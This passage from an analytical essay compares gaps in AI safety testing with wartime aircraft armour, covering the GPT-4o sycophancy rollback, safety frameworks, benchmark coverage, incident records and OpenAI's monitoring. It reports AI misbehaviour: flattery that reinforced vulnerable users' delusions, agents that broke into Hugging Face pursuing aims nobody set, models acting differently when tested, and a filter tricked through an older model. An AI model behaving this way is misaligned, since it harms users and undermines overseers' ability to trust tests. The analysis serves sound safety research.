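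The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 10 points more than a flattering one on the old signals, and each of three changes shifts the gap 4 points in favour of flattery. Any one change leaves the honest answer 6 points ahead, and any two leave it 2 points ahead. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2 points, and training starts to favour it. A team that tested the changes one at a time would not see the order reverse.

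OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one by one. The evidence about memory is especially thin, because the company had seen it make sycophancy worse only in some cases. The claim about the thumbs buttons is easier to believe, because people tend to reward flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than answers that disagreed with them.

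### The checks before release

OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
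| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users liked it better than the old version | They seemed to |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations, much like the fighter's armour, were designed for danger from an enemy. OpenAI also tested for some other faults, such as made-up facts, but it used those tests mainly to track progress and seldom to block a release.

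The A/B test made this fault look like a benefit because it measured what people prefer. If they prefer flattering answers, a more sycophantic model will do better.

Such a test is also too small to reveal rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users. They might be the least likely to press thumbs-down on an answer that confirmed their delusions, so the worst cases could be absent from the data, like Wald's missing bombers.

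The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

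The decision was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. Testers probably feel uneasy about many harmless changes, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But good results on tests that do not measure sycophancy are hardly evidence against a tester who has noticed something like it, so OpenAI had less reason to overrule its testers than its many good results seemed to give it.

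### A known failure without a test

Researchers had been studying sycophancy since at least 2022, the date of the earliest work on the subject in the reference list of *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025). Another paper on that list, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, proposed a remedy in 2023, two years before the update.

Staff at OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, had a passage on avoiding sycophancy in the version dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the checks before release.

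Sycophancy was therefore a known failure that had not been tested for. The cyclic attack on KataGo, by contrast, could not have been on any list of Go tactics before someone thought of it, and only an open-ended search was likely to find it. Catching sycophancy would have required just a test, a pass mark, and somebody with the authority to stop the release. OpenAI had a working score for sycophancy by August 2025, so the test cannot have been very hard to build.

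In OpenAI's defence, developers know of far more possible faults than they can test for, and hindsight makes the right choice look obvious. The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI wrote that many now relied on it for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. The P-47's role changed too, but commanders ordered it to attack ground targets, whereas ChatGPT's users changed its role themselves. OpenAI could easily have foreseen the flattery, though it was harder to predict how much harm it might do.

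### What OpenAI did next

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones.

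These are large improvements over the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had restored as more balanced, but they may be somewhat overstated. If similar scoring software produced both the training signal and the test results, GPT-5 could have learned to raise its scores in ways that people would not notice or value.

A model could also score better on sycophancy and still handle distressed users badly. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* introduced new tests made from conversations chosen to be difficult. On these tests, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in only 27 per cent of the mental health conversations and 50 per cent of those about emotional reliance. An updated version scored 92 and 97 per cent. OpenAI added both subjects to its standard safety tests for future models, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists them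 beside extremism and hate.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. In the automated test, undesirable answers fell by almost nine tenths, from 73 per cent for the August GPT-5 to 8 per cent for the updated model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that the August model was more than 25 per cent better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The clinicians should therefore have seen the bigger drop, because they compared the updated model with the weaker GPT-4o. Either their conversations were very different or the automated score was too generous. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

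Some users disliked the less flattering model. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* describes many complaints and requests to bring back GPT-4o, although Newgas thinks that tighter usage limits and a poorly managed launch also annoyed people. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but did not do so until February 2026. It still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

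By September 2026, pre-release tests covered more of these risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations in which the risk of self-harm becomes clear only gradually, and on emotional reliance among users under 18. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on both.

### How much harm sycophancy does

The best experiments concern ordinary quarrels. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the person had behaved badly, but the models approved of the behaviour 51 per cent of the time. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up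 commendable.

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the sycophantic model felt about 25 per cent more in the right than the others and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They were also 13 per cent more likely to want to use the model again. In similar experiments with imagined conflicts, telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not protect them from this effect.

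These effects came from a single conversation and did not depend on the participants being unusually vulnerable. But the experiments measured people's intentions right after the conversation, and compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral answer. They do not show what months of flattery do to somebody with delusions.

A test that records only passes and failures can also miss much of the problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that 18.78 per cent of answers received a passing verdict but scored high for sycophancy.

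Evidence about distressed users is weaker. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among the 500 million weekly users in April, this would be 750,000 people, and about 350,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. The figures also include many people who would have been in distress without ChatGPT.

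Users' reports suggest how the harm might happen. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, studied Reddit discussions and found people worried about delusions, addiction and unsupervised psychological support. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users thought isolated or mentally ill people were most at risk, though many found the flattery merely irritating. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, so neither study can show how common the harm is.

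### The lawsuits

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which cites the Associated Press, the suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and had named long conversations as an area to improve.

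A California court coordinated twelve such cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight American states filed their own suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent on its product. Families were still fighting their cases in San Francisco in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

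The lawsuits cover a much longer period of ChatGPT's behaviour than a few days in April. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that the chatbot was already reinforcing some people's delusions before the update, so withdrawing the update removed only the worst of the flattery.

What OpenAI knew may matter in court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death case while the state cases went ahead. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has acknowledged that it knew its model could be sycophantic. The families would have to prove separately that it knew flattery could make a suicidal or delusional person worse.

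## What safety frameworks list and what tests cover

The US Army Air Forces recorded what brought down each fighter, as far as anyone knew, so we can compare the losses with the armour. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI. Developers publish lists of the risks they guard against, researchers have counted what some tests examine, and a few organisations record harms after they happen. These records are hard to combine, but they give a rough idea of whether AI defences cover the sources of harm.

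### The risks on the lists

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes features that company policies share, such as conditions for halting development and an intention to update the policy periodically.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four "systemic" risks, which the table compares with those in two OpenAI documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in Europe and California.

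| Risk | EU code, 2025 | OpenAI's own policy, April 2025 | OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Tracked | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Listed | Under research | Listed, threat models under research |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Tracked | Listed |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Dropped | Listed, approach exploratory |
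| Loss of control | Listed | Self-improvement tracked, other parts under research | Listed, mostly exploratory |

By 2025, the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered similar risks. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that automate AI research, and listed cyberattacks as still under investigation. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, as well as harmful manipulation.

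OpenAI tracked "persuasion" until April 2025, when it began handling the subject through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Its 2026 document covers manipulation again, presumably because the EU code includes it. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

A framework can list a risk without having a test for it. OpenAI is still working out how to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from manipulation, as it does for the other three risks in its 2026 framework. It thinks monitoring after release suits influence campaigns better than testing before release. It also says developers cannot fully study the threat from nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

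Some frameworks also include a search for risks that are not on the list. OpenAI planned one for "unknown unknowns" in its 2023 trial framework. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), one developer's set of commitments, lists the EU code's four risks and includes a step to identify others. OpenAI's 2026 framework relies on a general review that draws on the company's own research, outside experts and governments. Requiring a search is useful only if somebody has the time to do it and the authority to add what they find to the list.

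### What keeps a risk off the list

OpenAI's 2025 policy sets five conditions for tracking a risk:

1. There is a plausible path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. People could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could put it right afterwards.

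These conditions keep the list short, but they also exclude some serious harms. Ordinary fraud fails the fourth condition unless AI changes its scale or cost, and harm that builds up slowly may fail the fifth. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update nine days after it issued this policy, and the update's flattery would probably have failed several of the conditions.

The second condition is the most awkward, because a danger that nobody can measure may be just as serious as a measurable one. OpenAI therefore keeps a separate group of "research" categories, for which it works on threat models and tests. In 2025 these categories included a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards and to deliberately perform badly in tests.

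OpenAI's 2026 framework uses a much lower bar for severity. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 500 deaths in 500 unrelated households, the total would be ten times the framework's figure, but no single incident would reach it. The figures are only examples, so the definition doesn't exclude such harm, but it doesn't draw attention to it either.

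### Design-basis threats

Nuclear engineers decide what to protect against more formally. They cannot build a reactor to survive everything, so they choose the worst events it must withstand, called design-basis events, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest object that might crash into the building. A design-basis threat applies the same idea to attackers, and might specify how many there are, what weapons they carry and whether an employee helps them.

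The choice can be wrong. Engineers at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in March 2011 reached about 14 metres and flooded most of the backup generators.

Still, a design-basis event is better than a list of examples, because a wall that stops a 6-metre wave also stops every smaller one. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long experience of checking critical systems such as flight controls, discuss whether the method could work for AI. They think developers need a way to get from a few illustrative scenarios to a set that covers the possibilities, but warn that it may be hard to list enough kinds of event.

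AI attacks also can't always be ranked by size. For example, KataGo's defences stopped strong old attackers but not new ones with slightly different rings. The method should work better for quantities that have a scale, such as how much money an agent can spend or how many attempts an attacker can make.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to threats within the design basis from resilience to those beyond it, which include threats that designers knew about and dismissed and threats that nobody imagined. Engineers can often deal with expected threats by adding spare parts and fault tolerance. Preparing for unexpected threats may require more varied systems and more resources, which can make a system more expensive and less suited to the expected ones. Kang and colleagues found a similar conflict in their image classifiers.

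Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident to a modern civil aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its specification. The failures came earlier, when engineers decided which hazards the aircraft had to handle. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down after a single sensor failed, and the designers had not dealt with that hazard properly. AI defences may have the same weakness, and if so, better testing against the existing list of hazards will miss the biggest problems.

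Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that the AI lists are too narrow. In commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers focused on extreme harm by malicious users of future models. Bloomfield and Rushby point to harms that require neither malice nor a highly capable system, such as job losses to systems that are barely good enough and a flood of mediocre information that erodes trust in institutions. A small risk may also become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

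Part of this criticism is now out of date. The 2026 lists include loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user. Bloomfield and Rushby also found that company frameworks did not mention defence in depth, the use of several protective layers in case one fails, but OpenAI described such layers for its research computers in August 2026. Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint about everyday harms still applies, because OpenAI's list of risks does not include job losses or poor information.

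### What public benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well six public benchmarks cover the EU code, which lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do) that developers should evaluate. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions into these categories, and one question could belong to several.

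| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Ability to help with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
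| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
| Ability to do AI research | 0 |

The public tests seem to concentrate on everyday faults rather than the catastrophes that company frameworks focus on. Prandi and colleagues think the benchmarks reflect older worries about bias and misinformation, which developers could observe before models could act on their own.

The number of questions is a poor measure of protection. About five sixths of the questions on made-up facts come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in which any wrong answer counts as a made-up fact. The TruthfulQA benchmark has only 738 questions in this category, but its designers wrote them to get models to repeat common falsehoods. MMLU's total of 115,700 also appears to include almost 100,000 practice questions meant for training and not used for scoring.

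Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the EU code's four risks. They put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for weapons, 0.8 for cyberattacks and 0.4 for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading, because only 642 of the 171,846 questions counted under it, about 1 in 270, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The rest mostly test for invented facts and bias. These benchmarks therefore cover manipulation nearly as poorly as the other three risks.

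The language model that sorted the questions agreed well with experts on a sample of 597. But the rarest categories hardly affect that result. A random sample of that size has only about a one in twenty chance of including a weapons question, so the model could have missed many of them without anyone noticing. Even if it missed nine out of ten, the true number would be 170, still less than a tenth of one per cent of the total.

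A more serious limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues surveyed what five large developers used and found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The six benchmarks did not include these tests or the developers' own tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, describes evaluations covering five stages in making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. So the zeros in the table do not mean that nobody tests for these abilities.

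Prandi and colleagues reply that many of the specialised tests are confidential and follow no common standard. That is a good reason for regulators not to rely on public scores. Even if a model did very well on all six benchmarks, an outsider would still know almost nothing about whether it could help with a cyberattack.

### One listed risk caught, and one gap in monitoring

In 2026, OpenAI's own tests detected a danger listed in its safety framework. On 7 August the company decided that its Astra model might have reached "Critical" cyber ability, the framework's highest level. After further tests, it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model at that level, and the rating required stronger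 safeguards.

The July break-in at Hugging Face revealed a different problem, a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and their largest training runs. The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI did not state there whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from unmonitored runs, so the gap may not explain the break-in. Still, OpenAI had concentrated this defence where it expected danger, and it extended the monitoring after the incident.

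The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough checks. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers, a heavy load that helps explain why the company had not monitored everything before.

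OpenAI's 2025 policy also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, only for models with particular abilities. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered these safeguards. A model could reach the "High" level for biology without triggering them, although it needed a report on the subject if it could also carry out long tasks unaided. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

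### What incident records leave out

The closest thing to a loss table for AI is an incident database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news reports, includes frauds that used faked voices, wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition, and crashes of self-driving cars. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

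Reporting also distorts the mix of incidents in the database. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-driving cars have 10 serious crashes in a year and chatbots give 10,000 people harmful medical advice. Journalists report 8 of the crashes but only 1 in 1,000 cases of bad advice. The database then has 8 crashes and 10 cases of bad advice, even though bad advice was a thousand times more common. Crashes are more likely to be reported because they have witnesses and police reports, while someone who takes bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

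Wald could correct for missing aircraft because he knew how many had taken off. A database of AI harms rarely has the equivalent information, which is how many times people used each system and what share of harms reached the news. Developers can sometimes supply it by sampling their own traffic. OpenAI did this to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning, which nobody could have estimated from news stories.

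Failures inside AI companies may not become public. After reports that more of its agents had misbehaved on the public internet, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. On 16 September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. We can infer little from that number about how often such behaviour occurs, because the company chooses what to investigate and disclose.

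Successful protection is also hard to count, as it was for the US Army in Vietnam. A person who gives up on building a weapon after a chatbot refuses to help will not appear in an incident database.

### Common harms against rare catastrophes

Recorded incidents are mostly frauds, accidents and bad advice, while the frameworks concentrate on weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Judging by those incidents alone, developers might seem to have armoured the wrong places. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers a wider range of dangers from advanced AI, including deceptive content and unequal treatment through biased outputs as well as cyberattacks.

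OpenAI defends its emphasis by arguing that new kinds of severe risk may need strong safeguards before they cause any harm. The statistics support this. No AI-assisted attack has killed thousands of people in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If such attacks happened at random at a steady rate, four years without one would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an average of three every four years. The true rate is probably far lower, but the record alone can't rule that one out. Models are also changing so fast that the past four years are weak evidence about the next one.

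Comparing expected harm, as in the earlier example of fraud and weapons, doesn't settle the argument either, because the answer depends on guesses. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and one in 100,000 of them dies each year because of bad advice, which is 10,000 deaths a year. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, the expected number of deaths from attacks is the same. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, attacks would cause a tenth as many expected deaths as bad advice, and if it is 10 per cent, they would cause ten times as many.

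Guarding against catastrophic harms doesn't necessarily weaken protection against everyday ones. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the framework's threshold, and it is reasonable to reserve the power to halt development for the worst risks. But an everyday harm left to other teams still needs a test and somebody who can act on the result. OpenAI had neither for GPT-4o's flattery, and its focus on catastrophes was a weak reason to omit a test that would have taken little effort.

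### Looking for hazards nobody has listed

Systematic hazard analysis starts with what a system does and works through the ways each action could cause harm. In one version, system-theoretic process analysis, the analyst asks what happens if an action is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too short. An analyst who asks when a bill-paying agent's payment would be harmful will soon think of a bill with an altered account number, even if they have never heard of prompt injection.

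Engineers repeat the analysis after each change, because a fix can create new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system that puts out fires in an aircraft's electronics bay adds hazards of its own if it fails. Repeating the analysis might have caught the problem with Claude Fable 5.1's hacking filter, which sent suspicious requests to an older model that was easier to trick.

The method has a long record in aviation, but the 737 MAX shows that skilled engineers can still miss a hazard or underrate it. The method is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know all the ways customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest studying a range of typical applications in detail, instead of only the worst cases.

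In open-ended red-teaming, people or programs attack a system without being told which weakness to look for. This approach led to the "gift" attack on KataGo and the discovery of a fault in the software around Anthropic's classifiers. But a red team that finds nothing has shown little, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods provide very low confidence.

Some hazards appear only when many people use a system. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a way to look for them in real conversations. A model checks each conversation for signs that the user was not helped, such as a correction or a change of tone, and then tries to identify what went wrong. OpenAI reports that this method can reveal problems in rare situations that its developers had not expected, even when users have not noticed them.

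The method relies on the user's reactions, so it should work best when a failure annoys or confuses the user. It may work badly when the user likes the harmful answer, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery. It may also miss harm to other people, because a fraudster who gets a convincing letter to send to victims has no reason to complain.

Incident reporting covers some of these cases. Under its 2026 framework, OpenAI accepts reports from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. It investigates the cause and may then carry out a wider review. The changes after the Hugging Face break-in are evidence that an incident can lead to broader defences, although someone else's computers had already been attacked by then.

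A developer can also reassess a model before an incident, when the model's role changes. OpenAI's 2025 policy applies to an existing model if significant new features make its earlier safety report out of date. Its 2026 framework adds that, for models covered by the EU's AI Act, a new use or connection that materially increases risk can require a fresh assessment. That rule is stricter than the American live-fire law, which doesn't require another test for a new mission alone. It is easy to apply when the developer adds a web browser, but much harder when users gradually start asking the same chatbot for advice about their lives.

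## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The aircraft and the AI systems had gaps in their protection for similar reasons. But gunners mostly fired at whatever flew past, while many people who attack AI systems can search for a gap and aim at it.

### What the cases share

| Case | Expected danger | Danger that got through | Did the role change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-47 and P-51 | Enemy aircraft ahead or behind | Ground fire, much of it from the sides or below | Yes |
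| OV-10A | Rifle-calibre bullets | Heavier guns | No |
| KataGo | Opponents that played as it did | Opponents trained to beat it | No |
| Chat models used as agents | Harmful requests from users | Instructions planted in web pages and emails | Yes |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Questions about weapons | Other misuse, which they let through by design | No |
| GPT-4o update | Malicious users | Flattery of ordinary users | Partly, as more people asked for personal advice |

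Protection was usually limited because it had drawbacks. Armour added weight, and classifiers used computing power and blocked innocent questions. The lack of a flattery test for GPT-4o is an exception, since such a test would have taken little effort.

Aircraft designers and AI developers also chose early which threats to protect against. The P-47 and the chat models later changed roles, which made that choice out of date. The OV-10A and KataGo kept their roles but still faced unexpected threats, so gaps can appear without a change of role.

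People then looked for evidence where it was easiest to find. Mechanics could count holes only in the aircraft that came back, public benchmarks contained almost no questions about dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's trial measured what users liked.

These cases are well known mainly because something went wrong or researchers set out to break the system. A defence that suits its new role attracts little attention, so the cases show how gaps arise but not how common they are.

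### Shapes and inputs

A fighter has one shape, and every shot reaches it from some direction. Those directions can be divided into about 400 patches of 10° by 10°, so testers could in principle fire from every one. A shell from a slightly different angle usually does similar damage, which helps engineers estimate the damage from angles they have not tested.

A chat model can receive far more kinds of input than an aircraft faces kinds of threat. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different messages of 20 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many to test. Small differences between inputs can also matter more than small differences between shells. The Go program KataGo, for example, learned to handle one ring of stones and then lost to a slightly different one.

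Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated testing and repair can remove every weakness. Testers must always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, each repair must work, and later changes must not undo it. If there are N attacks, and testers have at least a chance ε of finding each remaining one in every round, then

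chance that any attack remains after t rounds ≤ N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

If there are 1,000 attacks and each round has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given one, the chance that any remain after 1,000 rounds is at most about 4 per cent.

Blocking attacks one at a time works only if the number of attacks stops growing, but longer conversations and new tools keep adding more. A developer might therefore block each attack eventually but always have some left to block.

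Testing finishes much sooner when each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose the 1,000 attacks form ten families of 100, and testers try one attack at random in each round. They need about 7,500 rounds on average to stop all 1,000 if each repair stops only the attack they tried, but about 29 if it stops the whole family. KataGo's training was closer to the first case, because the program had to learn about the rings almost one by one.

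The aircraft comparison is therefore a good reason to look for gaps in AI defences, but it can't tell us how large they are.

### Failures that nobody counts

Wald could work from the number of missing aircraft, but nobody has such a total for AI failures.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that recorded AI incidents rose by more than half in 2025, to 362, and calls such figures severe underestimates. This is plausible, since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and laws require them to report only fairly serious incidents, but nobody knows how large the shortfall is. Companies also miss some failures themselves, because a filter that misclassifies a harmful answer as harmless neither blocks nor records it.

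Incident databases therefore can't show a shift in the causes of harm as clearly as the American loss records did. Tests avoid this problem because testers know how many attacks they tried, but the tests cover only the routes the testers thought of.

### One weakness in every copy

Every P-47 had thin metal underneath, but a gunner had to hit each aircraft separately. Someone who finds a text that fools an AI model can send it to thousands of that model's users with almost no effort.

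If each of 1,000 aircraft independently has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the air force should expect to lose about 100 and would very rarely lose more than 130. If 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds an attack that works on all of them, the expected number of victims is also 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

Real attacks fall somewhere in between, because companies give their agents different tools and access. Still, a low average failure rate is less reassuring for a widely used model than for a fleet of aircraft.

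### Repairs in days

If somebody notices the failure, a poor threat model can do less lasting damage in software than in aircraft, because developers can correct it faster. The Il-2's gunners waited more than two years for a new aircraft that protected them better, whereas OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days.

Fast repair can also discourage attackers. In a second model, Majumdar and Chavan imagine an attacker and a defender racing to find the same weakness. An attacker who gets there first profits from it until the defender repairs it. An attacker who weighs up the costs will not bother to search if

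m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, and μ is the rate at which it repairs them after a break-in. The attacker gains v for each day the weakness stays open. Each unit of searching has productivity r and costs c. When mμ is below this threshold, the attacker's chance of winning the race is 1 − √(mμ ÷ threshold).

If m × μ is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Doubling the speed of repair lowers that chance to 29 per cent, because a weakness that closes sooner is worth less effort to find. Each break-in also lasts half as long on average, so the expected time the attacker can use the weakness falls by about 71 per cent.

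This model suits harm that builds up day by day, such as the theft of computing power. It is a poor guide when one successful attack is enough to cause the harm. Someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon, for example, still has them after the defence is repaired the next morning.

Repairs may also fail to last or to reach everyone. Further training can weaken a model's earlier protection, so developers have to repeat old tests after each change. An air force could order its own aircraft back to the workshop, but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a company cannot recall an open model's weights once it has released them.

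### Danger from the system itself

Aircraft could also endanger their own crews. Armour could not have saved the pilots whose Typhoons lost their tails. GPT-4o's flattery was similarly a fault in the system itself.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face are harder to compare with an aircraft, because they worked towards something nobody had asked for. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) also note in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that some models can behave differently in a test than in real use. Live-fire testing relies on a shell doing the same damage on the range as in combat. If a model can recognise a test, good results are weaker evidence that it is safe.

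A defence against outsiders may also miss threats that come from the AI itself. A filter on incoming text will not stop an agent that starts misbehaving without outside instructions. Developers need to monitor what the agent does and limit what it can reach.

### Fixed threats and attackers who choose

Imagine a defender with ten units of protection to divide between the front and the sides of a system. All the numbers are invented. Without protection every attack succeeds, and each unit lowers the success rate on its side by ten percentage points. Eighty per cent of attacks always come from the front. If the defender puts x units there and the rest on the sides, the overall success rate is

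0.8 × (1 − x/10) + 0.2 × (x/10)

With all ten units in front, only the 20 per cent of attacks that come from the sides succeed, compared with half of all attacks under an even split. If the attacker can see the protection and attack where it is weaker, putting all ten units in front means that every attack comes from the side and succeeds. An even split still lets only half succeed, wherever the attacker chooses to attack.

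| Units in front and on the sides | Success rate when 80% of attacks always come from the front | Success rate when the attacker picks the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 8 and 2 | 32% | 80% |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% |

The best defence against the fixed threat is therefore the worst against an attacker who chooses where to strike. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reach the same conclusion for a defender with many sites to protect. A defender facing chance events should concentrate its resources on the sites where protection does the most good, while one facing a deliberate attacker should spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. They add that the common practice of dividing resources in proportion to the risk, which is the split of eight and two in the table, is best in neither case.

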